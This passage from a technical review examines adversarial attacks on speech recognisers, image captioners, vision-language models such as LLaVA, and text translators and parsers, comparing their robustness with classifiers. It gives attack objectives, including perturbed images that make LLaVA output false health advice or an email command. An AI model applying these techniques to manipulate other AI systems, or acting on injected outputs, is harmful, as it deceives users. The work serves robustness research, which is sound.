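Recent work has found that untargeted attacks transfer very well between related models. Organisations often take a public recogniser and train it further on their own recordings. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked the public versions of four recognisers, including two sizes of Whisper, and tested the perturbed audio on private versions adapted to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. With perturbations at least 27 dB quieter than the speech, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Creating the attack required no queries to the private models.

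Their defence, which trains the private model on examples made with the public one, reduced the error rate under this attack to 27.8%. Ordinary adversarial training worked less well. Nafez and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the output, since a recogniser such as Whisper must choose among more than 50,000 tokens at every step of a long transcript. If they are right, a structured output makes a model harder to defend.

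Attacks can also work on live speech. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, used a language model to predict the next words from the first few seconds of a sentence, then generated noise to cover the following three seconds. They trained the noise generator to raise the CTC loss of a Wav2Vec 2.0 recogniser, whose word error rate rose from 2% to 35.6% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. When the noise could start without delay, the attack beat a PGD attack that had access to the whole recording. By the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, this suggests that the PGD attack could have been stronger, so a fully informed attacker may be able to raise the error rate well above 35.6%.

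Audio-language models take in sound and reply in text, so their outputs are even less constrained than transcripts. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) found that perturbations aimed at three such models partly survived compression and resampling, though how well varied with the model and the type of processing.

Researchers also use the same pretrained speech networks as classifiers. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) attacks Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM on four single-label tasks: recognising keywords, intentions, speakers and emotions. It uses untargeted perturbations at 30 dB, a level taken from earlier attacks on speech recognisers. Running the same attacks on transcription models built from these networks would compare the two kinds of output at full scale, with the same input, pretrained network and budget.

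## Captioners: generating an output word by word

A captioner takes a photograph and returns a sentence describing it. It takes the same input as an image classifier, and most captioners contain a network that can also work as a classifier. Researchers can therefore attack the same network with the same perturbation budget and compare the damage to a label with the damage to a sentence. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups concluded that captioners are inherently harder to attack than classifiers, but their own results give little support for this.

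### An exact gradient for a chosen caption

Show-and-Tell, a captioner from 2015, has two parts. The encoder, a convolutional network, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The decoder, a recurrent network, writes the caption one word at a time. At each step it takes the previous word and its memory of the earlier steps, and gives every word in the vocabulary a score. By the chain rule, the log-probability of a caption is a sum of one term per word, each depending on the words before it.

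An attacker who wants one particular caption can work around this dependence. The decoder's choice of each earlier word is a jump with no useful gradient, but the attacker already knows the whole target caption. The attacker can feed the decoder the target's earlier words instead of the decoder's own choices, and add up the losses for the next words. Developers usually train captioners the same way, using captions written by people.

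Suppose the target is "a dog runs". The decoder gives "a" a probability of 0.6, "dog" a probability of 0.1 after "a", and "runs" a probability of 0.3 after "a dog". The loss is 0.51 + 2.30 + 1.20 ≈ 4.02. The attacker gets an exact gradient for all three words, even if the decoder would currently write "a cake".

This shortcut also correctly predicts what a greedy decoder will do. If each target word scores highest given the target words before it, the decoder picks the first one, feeds it back, and reaches the second step with exactly the input the attacker assumed. The same holds at every later step. A beam search compares whole sentences, so it may still choose another caption. If "a" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" follows it with 0.4, the total for "a dog" is 0.20. If "two" has a probability of 0.4 and "dogs" follows it with 0.9, the total for "two dogs" is 0.36, so the beam search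 chooses "two dogs".

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, built an attack on this principle and named it Show-and-Fool. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who made the ShapeShifter stop signs.) It minimises

c · loss + ‖δ‖²

where δ is the perturbation and c sets how much success matters compared with size. When an attempt fails, the attack raises c tenfold, and once it succeeds, it looks for a smaller c that still works. For the loss, they applied the logit-margin loss to each word, so that words with a large enough lead drop out of the gradient. The negative log-probability gave similar results.

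They attacked Show-and-Tell on 1,000 photographs from COCO. The target for each photograph was the caption that Show-and-Tell had given to another randomly chosen photograph, and only an exact match counted. The attack succeeded on 95.8% of the photographs, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.213 for pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. Spread evenly over a 299-by-299-pixel colour image, the usual input size for this encoder, that is about half an 8-bit step per value. A thousand optimisation steps took 38 seconds.

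Chen and colleagues targeted only sentences that Show-and-Tell was known to produce, because a captioner trained without passive sentences, for example, may be unable to write one. This choice made success more likely, but it seems fair in a comparison with classifiers, since an attack isn't expected to produce a label that the classifier doesn't have.

### Keywords with no fixed position

Chen and colleagues also tried a looser goal, in which the caption only had to contain one, two or three chosen keywords. In one example, the model captioned a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

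Here the attacker doesn't know where in the sentence each keyword should go. Let zₜ(k) be the raw score of word k at position t, and let K₁, …, K_M be the keywords. The loss is

Σⱼ minₜ max( max_{k≠Kⱼ} zₜ(k) − zₜ(Kⱼ) , −κ )

For each keyword, the minimum selects the position where the keyword is closest to being the top-scoring word. If "dog" trails the top word by 4 points at the second position, 1.5 at the fifth and 3 at the seventh, the attack tries to close the gap at the fifth.

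The attacker has no target sentence to feed to the decoder either. Show-and-Fool first feeds in the original caption, then replaces it every five steps with the captioner's current output for the altered image. The gradient is then exact only for the sentence the attacker feeds in, which may differ from the one the captioner finally outputs.

Two keywords can also compete for the same position. Suppose "dog" is the top word at the second position, with "cat" 0.1 points behind. At the fifth position, "cat" is 3 points behind the top word. The minimum for "cat" is therefore at the second position, but raising its score there would push out "dog". To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added a gate. Once a keyword is the top word at a position, the gate replaces the other keywords' terms there with a very large number, so the minimum for "cat" moves to the fifth position.

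| Goal | Success rate | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 |
| Complete caption | 95.8% | 2.213 |

Oddly, the attack used larger perturbations to produce two or three keywords than to produce a complete caption. The keywords came from captions that Show-and-Tell had given to other photographs, so a perturbation that produces one of those captions in full also produces its keywords. The smallest perturbation for the keywords therefore can't be larger than the smallest one for the caption. The likely explanation is that the keyword loss guides the attack less well, because it lacks the exact gradient that comes with a single target.

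### Counting the possible captions

Chen and colleagues describe attacks on captioners as strictly harder than attacks on classifiers. A targeted attack on a classifier usually gets harder as the number of labels grows. If each caption counts as a label, they argue, the attacker has to reach one label out of an "almost infinite number", and that label takes up almost none of the space of possible inputs. *Seq2Sick* makes a similar argument about text.

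To make a greedy decoder write a particular ten-word caption from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an attacker has to make each of the ten words score higher than 9,999 others. That is about 100,000 conditions, compared with 999 for a targeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 labels. Doubling the caption's length doubles the number of conditions but squares the number of possible captions, so the number of captions is a poor measure of the attacker's task. Attacking the captioner may well be harder than attacking the classifier, but not in proportion to the 10⁴⁰ possible captions.

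The images that produce a given caption can be a tiny share of all images, and one of them can still be close to the original. Their share determines how long a random search would take, but for an attacker who uses a gradient, the distance from the original to the nearest such image matters instead. Similarly, a thin line that winds across a sheet of paper can pass close to every point while covering almost none of the paper's area.

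The measurements fit this reasoning. Targeting a complete caption instead of one keyword increased the mean distortion by 39%, while the number of possible outputs grew from the size of the vocabulary to many orders of magnitude more. Carlini and Wagner's results for longer target transcripts in speech follow the same pattern.

A large output space is, if anything, a weakness against an untargeted attack. In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) lowered the probability of the original caption and got ungrammatical sentences. They point out that every meaningful caption is surrounded by many meaningless ones, and they saw no point in measuring how often such an attack succeeds.

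### Fooling the classifier inside the captioner

To support their claim, Chen and colleagues also attacked Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier that Show-and-Tell uses as its encoder. They ran two targeted attacks on 800 photographs that it labelled correctly, using iterative FGSM and C&W, the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Both attacks made the classifier return the chosen label for every photograph. They then gave the altered photographs to Show-and-Tell.

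Under a lenient test for success, a caption counted for the target label "broccoli" if it contained "broccoli", "vegetable", "food" or any other word from up to five levels of broader categories. Even so, only 22.4% of the C&W images (mean distortion 2.870) and 34.5% of the FGSM images (mean distortion 15.596) succeeded. Chen and colleagues took this to confirm that captioners are inherently harder to attack.

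However, these experiments measured transfer from one objective to another. The attacks optimised the classifier's final scores, which the captioner never uses. Each score is a weighted sum of features, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. An attacker can make "broccoli" the top label by shifting the features slightly in a few directions, without making them resemble the features of a real photograph of broccoli. The decoder uses the features themselves, which may still contain most of the original content. Training the captioner may also have changed the encoder's weights.

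The reverse experiment would probably give a similar result. An image optimised to produce a caption about broccoli might not make the classifier choose "broccoli", but that would not show that classifiers are harder to attack than captioners. The direct attack on the same captioner is a better guide. It inserted a chosen keyword into the caption 97.1% of the time, with less distortion than either classifier attack.

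*Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can control the caption through the encoder alone, without any knowledge of the decoder. The attack changes a source photograph to reduce the squared distance between its features at a hidden layer and those of a target photograph. If the features match closely, the decoder receives almost the same input as it would for the target photograph and tends to write the same caption.

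At the largest budget, Show-and-Tell gave the altered photographs exactly the target's caption 64.1% of the time, and Show-Attend-and-Tell, which uses the image features again before each word, did so 66.7% of the time. Many of the other captions were close. On Show-and-Tell, 90.1% scored above 0.15, a low threshold, on METEOR, a measure of similarity that allows for synonyms.

The earlier attacks on captioners by Chen and colleagues seem to have failed largely because they aimed at the wrong layer. Aafaq and colleagues also attacked only the image network, but they targeted the classifier's hidden features instead of its final scores. They got whole sentences right more often than the earlier attacks had got a single related word (22.4% and 34.5%). The size of the gap is uncertain because the two studies used different photographs and distortions. Aafaq and colleagues make the same comparison,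 but agree with Chen and colleagues that captioners are inherently harder to attack.

### Captions with blanks

Xu and colleagues give a different reason to expect captioners to be hard to attack. They argue that dependencies between words may make the gradient of a structured loss difficult to compute, whereas classifiers, detectors and segmentation networks have factorised losses with easy gradients. The problem arises when the attacker targets a partial caption, fixing the words at some positions and leaving the others free. Show-and-Fool had already demonstrated that it does not arise for a complete target caption.

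The probability of a partial caption is the sum over every way of filling the blanks:

P(fixed words | x) = Σ P(fixed words, free words | x)

With three blanks and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the sum over possible ways to fill the blanks has 10¹² terms. Dynamic programming can compute a similar sum exactly for speech recognisers, because the probability of each alignment is a product of per-frame probabilities. This doesn't work for captioners, because each prediction depends on all the words before it.

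Xu and colleagues tried two approximations. The first, generalised expectation maximisation (GEM), alternates between two steps:

1. With the image held fixed, estimate how likely each word is at each blank, treating the blanks as independent.
2. With these estimates held fixed, change the image to raise the average log-probability of the complete captions, using only the three likeliest words at each blank. Three blanks then give 27 captions instead of 10¹².

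The second approximation, a structural support vector machine (SVM) with latent variables, fills each blank with a single word. It then finds the strongest competing caption and changes the image to increase the target caption's score relative to that competitor's.

They tested both on 1,000 COCO photographs with five target captions each, again taken from the captioner's own outputs. The table gives success rates in per cent.

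| Words left free | Show-Attend-and-Tell, GEM | Show-Attend-and-Tell, SVM | Show-and-Tell, GEM | Show-and-Tell, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 98.1 | 44.0 | 49.2 |
| One | 91.5 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Two | 75.9 | 84.7 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Three | 56.0 | 75.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

On Show-Attend-and-Tell, success fell from 99.3% to 56.0% as the goal became easier. Xu and colleagues made each partial caption by removing words from a complete one, so any image that produces the complete caption also satisfies the partial one. An attacker could have restored the missing words, targeted the complete caption and succeeded at least 99.3% of the time. The decline therefore comes from the approximations used for partial captions. A goal with no exact gradient offers the captioner little protection if the attacker can replace it with a stricter goal that has one.

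Show-and-Tell looks much more robust in this table. Xu and colleagues explain that it receives the image features only once, before the first word, so the gradient for a late word has to pass back through every earlier step. Words near the end of the caption were harder to control. Sequential output does affect the attacker's gradient, but this doesn't show that adversarial images are rare or far from the originals. Show-and-Fool had succeeded on 95.8% of photographs with the same kind of captioner. Aafaq and colleagues, whose attack bypasses the decoder, found Show-and-Tell almost as easy to fool as Show-Attend-and-Tell.

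When Xu and colleagues reran Show-and-Fool on another copy of Show-and-Tell, it succeeded only 65.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GEM. They used one fixed trade-off between success and perturbation size for all images, whereas Chen and colleagues had adjusted it for each image. This may explain much of the difference between their Show-and-Fool results. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, changing the trade-off by making GEM's penalty on perturbation size 100 times larger reduced its success rate from 99.3% to 41.3% and the mean distortion from 4.28 to 0.75.

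### One encoder as classifier and captioner

Newer captioners can be compared more directly with classifiers because many of them use the image encoder of CLIP, which can also classify images. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar feature vectors. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest. The vision-language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo pass features from the same encoder to a language model, which can write a caption or answer questions. Researchers can replace the encoder with another version without changing the rest of the model.

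Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested both uses of CLIP, classification and captioning, with L∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Without a defence, at 2/255, CLIP's average accuracy on 13 classification datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0%, and the CIDEr score of LLaVA's captions for COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 4.0. CIDEr compares a caption with several written by people and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. The attack on each photograph ended once its caption scored below 10, so the remaining 4.0 points are not evidence of robustness.

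Differences appear only with adversarially trained encoders. TeCoA trains CLIP as a classifier on adversarial ImageNet images. FARE (Schlarmann and colleagues) trains without labels by keeping the features of an altered image close to those that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. DAFT, introduced in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds a second term that also keeps the features close to those of the image's caption.

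The table shows what percentage of the clean score remains under attack, calculated from the averages in the two studies. The captioner is LLaVA, and its score is the average CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. The robust encoders were all trained with a budget of 4/255.

| Study | Encoder | Classifier, 2/255 | Captioner, 2/255 | Classifier, 4/255 | Captioner, 4/255 |
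|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | Original CLIP | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | TeCoA | 78 | 58 | 59 | 40 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | FARE | 75 | 54 | 53 | 39 |
| Wang and colleagues | Original CLIP | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | TeCoA | 67 | 41 | 41 | 32 |
| Wang and colleagues | FARE | 65 | 47 | 37 | 37 |
| Wang and colleagues | DAFT | 68 | 51 | 40 | 40 |

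With a robust encoder, the captioner usually keeps a smaller share of its score under attack than the classifier does, and never a noticeably larger one. If captioners were inherently harder to attack, the table should show them keeping a larger share.

These results do not show that captioners are easier to attack, however. CIDEr may fall when a caption loses a detail, while accuracy falls only when the label changes. Retained accuracy also varies greatly between classification datasets. At 2/255, the FARE encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues kept 93% of its accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad classes, and 37% on a set of aircraft models that are hard to tell apart. The captioner's 54% is well within that range, so the difficulty of the task may matter more than whether the output is a label or a sentence.

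The captioning results also depend heavily on the attack. Schlarmann and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier one on OpenFlamingo with a FARE encoder. At 2/255, the CIDEr score was 67.9 under the earlier attack and 30.4 under the new one, so a comparison based on the earlier attack would have made the captioner look more than twice as robust. The new attack tries several human captions of the same photograph and keeps the most damaging result. It also took 40 minutes instead of five hours, because it runs the slow high-precision steps only on photographs that have survived the faster ones.

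### Exact sentences from vision-language models

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA return sentences unrelated to captions, including false health advice and a command for sending an email. They tried six such targets on 25 photographs each. With the original CLIP encoder and a budget of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded after 10,000 steps. Attacks can therefore succeed without the early experiments' restriction to captions the model had given other photographs, at least when the captioner is built on a large language model.

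After only 500 steps, the success rate at 2/255 was 59.3%, ranging from seven of 25 photographs for the email command to all 25 for a short insult. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough for every target. As in pose estimation, a short attack would have made the model look partly robust, although more computation was enough to break it.

With the robust encoders, the same attack never succeeded at 2/255. At 4/255, it succeeded in at most 3.3% of attempts on encoders trained with the smaller budget, and never on those trained with 4/255. Even with the latter encoders, untargeted attacks removed about 60% of LLaVA's CIDEr score, so an attacker could make the captions much worse but could not choose what they said. The study reports no separate success rate for chosen labels, so it is unclear whether making a classifier lose the right label is also much easier than making it return a chosen one.

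### How much of the attack happens in the encoder

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have different language models but the same encoder, and adversarial images transfer between them. At 4/255, images that Schlarmann and colleagues made on OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO to 25.5, and images made on LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's to 8.3. With a robust encoder in place of the original, the transferred images did almost no harm. The perturbations therefore seem to work mainly by changing the encoder's features, not by exploiting how a particular decoder generates text.

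In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) left the language model out of the attack. They altered COCO photographs so that the encoder no longer matched each one with its captions. They then tested whether the encoder could still find a correct caption in the whole collection, and whether the caption written by the complete model could still be used to find one.

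| Model | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder alone | 57.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |
| LLaVA, using CLIP | 36.6% | 13.1% | 33.0% |
| EVA-CLIP encoder alone | 64.1% | 1.1% | 42.1% |
| InstructBLIP, using EVA-CLIP | 37.8% | 1.9% | 27.4% |

PGD, which uses the whole perturbation budget, severely damaged the written captions even though the attack ignored the language model. C&W searches for a small perturbation that only just changes the encoder's prediction, and much of its effect disappeared in the complete model. This may also partly explain why so few of Chen and colleagues' classifier attacks carried over to Show-and-Tell. An attacker has to move the features well past the classifier's boundary for the damage to persist through further processing.

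Cui and colleagues also found that a model could still answer questions about parts of the image the attack had not targeted. After an attack on the sheep in one photograph, LLaVA described the animals wrongly but answered other questions about the scene correctly. A caption usually names the main object, so an attack on that object makes the caption wrong. A vision-language model answering a specific question may rely on other features of the image or on information in the question itself.

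### Robustness passed on from classifiers

If the encoder largely determines how easily a captioner fails, training the encoder as a robust classifier should also protect the captions. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust-LLaVA* with two large encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained to classify images, first on web data and then on ImageNet. They trained LLaVA to use these encoders without adversarially training the language model. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO.

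| Encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| Robust classifier, ViT-H | 108.4 | 88.7 | 73.6 | 43.9 |
| Robust classifier, ViT-G | 110.4 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 47.1 |

The captioner kept 69% of its score at 4/255 when its encoder was the largest robust classifier, compared with 30% when its encoder was FARE. The encoders differ in size, training data and amount of adversarial training, so the table does not show which difference caused the gap. But a captioner can clearly inherit a great deal of robustness from a classifier, as segmentation networks and detectors can.

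However, classification and captioning do not always gain or lose robustness together. Wang and colleagues trained several variants of their encoder. Training with category labels instead of captions lowered both average classification accuracy at 2/255, from 38.9% to 26.5%, and average CIDEr, from 41.5 to 26.3. Training another variant to push image features away from an extra, randomly chosen caption hardly changed classification accuracy (38.4%) but lowered CIDEr to 34.0.

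Some defences also protect the classifier better than the captioner. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) tested CLIPure, which tries to remove the perturbation from CLIP's representation of the image. CLIPure performed poorly on vision-language tasks but was effective for classification. The paper attributes this to the classifier, which uses only one summary vector and doesn't have to generate text. LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each part of the image, so a defence that cleans only the summary vector doesn't protect it.

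Most of this evidence comes from one small family of captioners. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) still swaps encoders in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and attacks it at 2/255. In newer systems whose encoder and language model are trained together, the decoder may have more influence on how easily an attack succeeds.

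## Text models: when the input is discrete too

Captioners and speech recognisers take continuous input, but translators, summarisers and parsers take text, which is discrete: the smallest possible change is a different character or word. Text classifiers also take discrete input, so any protection it provides is not an advantage of structured outputs.

### Gradients that lead to no real word

A text model first turns each word into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers. Everything after that step is continuous, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. But following the gradient almost never leads to the embedding of a real word.

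Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the original word is at (0, 0), and the gradient points to the right. After a small step to (0.3, 0), the nearest word is still the original, so rounding to the nearest word undoes the change. After a larger step to (2, 0), the nearest word might be at (1.8, 1.5). Rounding to that word also moves the embedding 1.5 upwards, although the gradient pointed only to the right. When Cheng and colleagues optimised the embeddings freely and rounded only at the end, all 100 of their attempts to insert chosen keywords into a summary failed.

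Attackers can instead use the gradient to score real words. If word i has the embedding wᵢ, replacing it with a word whose embedding is w changes the loss by approximately

(w − wᵢ) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to wᵢ. For a sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 40,000, one gradient gives estimates for all 800,000 possible replacements. However, the estimate assumes that the loss is linear, and it is least reliable for words far from the original, which tend to get the most extreme scores.

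Neither problem depends on the model's output. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (*Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, 2020) describe the same missing derivatives in attacks on classifiers of news headlines, bank transactions and medical insurance records. They add that an attacker may not be able to make every change. For example, someone trying to improve a credit score can add a transaction to the bank's records but can't delete one.

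### How Seq2Sick chooses words

Seq2Sick, the attack that Cheng and colleagues published in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2020, returns to real words at every step instead of only at the end. If xᵢ is the embedding of word i and δᵢ the change to it, the attack minimises

L(x + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ min_w ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

with the condition that every xᵢ + δᵢ is the embedding of a real word. The last term pulls each vector towards its nearest word, so that the rounding moves it less.

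The middle term, called the group lasso, keeps the number of changed words small. At each step it shortens every δᵢ by the same amount and sets any that are shorter than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, changes of length 0.2, 0.4 and 3 become 0, 0 and 2.5, so only one word still differs. The more usual penalty on the squared length would shrink all three in proportion, and every word in the sentence might be replaced.

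Cheng and colleagues attacked two recurrent networks, a summariser and an English-to-German translator. One attack aimed for an output that differed from the original at every word position. The other aimed for an output containing one, two or three keywords, using the same loss as Show-and-Fool. The table combines the results for the three summarisation datasets, whose source texts averaged 30 to 36 words. The translator's source sentences averaged 11.5 words.

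| Goal | Summariser, success | Summariser, words changed | Translator, success | Translator, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 84–86% | 2.2–2.9 | 89% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.6–99.8% | 2.0–2.3 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 88–97% | 5.0–5.6 | 91% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 37–43% | 8.9–9.4 | 70% | 5.3 |

An attack can meet the first goal while barely changing the meaning of the output. For example, adding one word to turn the summary "floods on river continue" into "severe floods on river continue" changes the word at every position.

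The drop at three keywords is large, but Show-and-Fool had no such drop and inserted three keywords into captions 96% of the time. Both attacks had to control a sentence, but only Show-and-Fool could make slight changes to its input, by adjusting pixels. Discrete input may therefore explain much of the difference. The choice of keywords may also matter. Show-and-Fool took its keywords from captions the model had already produced, while Cheng and colleagues drew theirs at random from the vocabulary, and three random words may not fit into one short summary.

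### When the altered sentence means something else

Some of these successes are not clearly errors. Seq2Sick made the summariser write "police arrest" by changing "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". It got "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") from the translator by putting the word "dog" into the English sentence, and a good translator should translate "dog" as "Hund".

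Cheng and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to check whether altered sentences kept their meaning, and its result changed for only 2.2% of 500 sentences. This is a weak test, because replacing "Korea" with "detectives" changes what a sentence is about without making it more positive or negative.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a stricter standard, in which an attack must keep the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source, from 0 to 1, and let d be the relative fall in the translation's similarity to a correct one. An attack succeeds if

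s + d > 1

or, equivalently, if d is greater than 1 − s, so that the output has lost more than the source. In one of their examples, three misspellings in a French sentence left a source similarity of 0.81, but the translator returned only "de plus." and d was 0.84. The total is 1.65, a clear success.

The result depends on the similarity measure. Michel and colleagues asked French and English speakers to rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 and compared the ratings with three automatic measures. chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, matched the ratings best. It had a correlation of 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU, so even chrF is a rough substitute for human judgement.

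They then replaced three words per sentence, using the gradient score described above. One version of the attack allowed any replacement, another allowed only the ten words with the nearest embeddings, and a third allowed only misspellings made by swapping or repeating letters. The table shows s + d for French-to-English translation, both measured by chrF.

| Permitted replacements | Recurrent translator, whole words | Transformer, parts of words |
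|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 + 0.26 = 1.00 | 0.73 + 0.25 = 0.98 |
| Ten nearest words | 0.78 + 0.15 = 0.93 | 0.77 + 0.19 = 0.95 |
| Misspellings | 0.87 + 0.24 = 1.10 | 0.88 + 0.18 = 1.06 |

Misspellings averaged above 1 in all twelve combinations of model and language. Unrestricted replacements did so in one, and replacements drawn from the ten nearest words did so in none. The measure partly favours misspellings because they leave most characters in place. By another measure (METEOR), the nearest-word replacements were closer to the original meaning for Czech and German.

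By this standard, translation models look much more robust than undefended image models, since three misspellings lower their score by only about a fifth. Michel and colleagues did not attack a classifier, though they note that their method would extend to one if the success threshold were adapted. Under the current threshold, any attack that changed the label would count as a success unless it preserved nothing of the source, because a wrong label gives d = 1.

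### Parsers and taggers: the right answer moves

A dependency parser builds a tree by linking each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Changing a word can change the correct tree even if the sentence still means roughly the same. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "I am a writer". If an attack changes "am" to "fires", the correct tree changes, even after the grammar is corrected to "I fire a writer". The attacker doesn't know the new tree, so they can't tell whether the parser is now wrong, and they can't compute a useful gradient for the next step.

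In *SHARP*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They replaced the same share of words in sentences for a parser and for a sentiment classifier, then asked people to label the results. The correct tree had changed in about 80% of cases and the correct sentiment in about 20%. They used a different attack for each model, but the altered sentences were about equally fluent and close to the originals. This group overlaps with Han and colleagues and is not the one that studied multitask attacks.

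This makes a parser's robustness harder to measure. Suppose a parser and a classifier are right on 100 sentences, and an attack changes each model's output on 90 of them. If the attack also changes the correct sentiment of 20 sentences, the classifier is wrong on at least 70. If it changes the correct tree of 80 sentences, the parser may be wrong on only 10. Counting changed outputs would give both attacks a success rate of 90%.

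Han and colleagues used two other parsers, A and B, as judges. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, an altered sentence scores well if the judges agree with each other but not with the parser under attack, V:

r = sim(A, B) + (1 − sim(V, A)) + (1 − sim(V, B))

Here sim is the share of words for which two parsers choose the same head. If the judges agree on 90% of words and V agrees with each of them on 60%, r is 1.7. If the judges agree on only 50%, r falls to 1.3. The lower score allows for the possibility that the sentence is ambiguous.

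Han and colleagues trained a network to rewrite sentences, rewarding it for a high value of this score, for fluency and for similarity to the original. SHARP uses the score in a separate search for each sentence, repeatedly replacing, inserting or deleting a word. Early in the search it often accepts random changes, and later it mostly keeps the best candidates. Neither method needs gradients from the parser under attack.

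By Han and colleagues' measure, the parser disagreed with the judges at least once in 40.7% of unaltered sentences, and their attack raised this to 89.0%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this measure counted words on which the judges disagreed with each other as errors. Correcting this lowered the figures to 21.0% and 53.8%. With SHARP, the parser made at least one error in every sentence.

People also checked 50 altered sentences per attack. The table gives the results Zhang and colleagues report, including those for an earlier attack by Zheng and colleagues. The earlier attack could replace at most 15% of the words, each with a word of the same part of speech.

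| Task | Attack | Words wrong | Sentences with an error | Meaning kept (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Zheng and colleagues | 15% | 42% | 4.1 |
| Parsing | Han and colleagues | 24% | 70% | 3.2 |
| Parsing | SHARP | 38% | 93% | 3.7 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Han and colleagues | 8% | 52% | 3.2 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | SHARP | 10% | 89% | 3.6 |

As in the linear example, making one output wrong is much easier than making most of them wrong. Even SHARP, which has no fixed limit on how many words it can change, left 62% of the parser's links and 90% of the tagger's labels correct.

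Some of the parser's weaknesses can be found without an elaborate search. It parsed "It is widely expected that they will." correctly but failed when Zhang and colleagues removed the full stop. It also made an error on each of 100 questions of the form "What does [first name] [surname] like?"

Semantic parsers, which translate a question into a formal query, have similar problems. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021) found that they resist single-word substitutions fairly well. Reordering a sentence or translating it into another language and back caused more errors, but these methods produced few valid adversarial examples. Many of the automatic edits changed the question's meaning.

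### The missing comparison with text classifiers

Cheng and colleagues argue that sequence models are more robust than image classifiers, partly because people notice a changed word more easily than a changed pixel. But a changed word is just as noticeable in the input to a text classifier, so the claim needs a comparison with text classifiers under a similar number of word changes.

Fursov and colleagues give seven examples in which they used HotFlip, a gradient-based method from 2017, to attack a news classifier. The headlines are four to six words long. HotFlip changed one word in five of them and two words in the others. In one example, "Tunisian president ben ali reelected" became "nba president ben ali reelected". Here too the attack may have changed the correct answer, because a headline about the president of a basketball league arguably belongs under sport.

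Cheng and colleagues also report that changing one word with HotFlip altered 98.8% of translations and 76.2% of summaries, so translation models are not hard to attack if any change to the output counts as success. In seven chosen examples, Seq2Sick had to change two to four words to replace the output at every position, more than HotFlip needed for most of the headlines. But the source sentences were also longer than the headlines, and these examples do not give a success rate.

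*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) comes closer to a shared method. It uses gradients to find a short sequence of words that causes a chosen error when added to any input. It found such triggers for text classifiers, question-answering models and text generators, so the same kind of search works for single labels and for sentences. The goals differ, though, because a trigger for a generator only has to make a set of target texts more likely. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) looks for triggers that are more natural than 2019 triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes", but tests them only on sentiment analysis.

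None of these studies fairly compares structured-output models with classifiers. A fair comparison would require the same source sentences, the same limit on changed words, the same search method, comparable attack goals and human checks that the changes preserved meaning.

### One language model with one output or many

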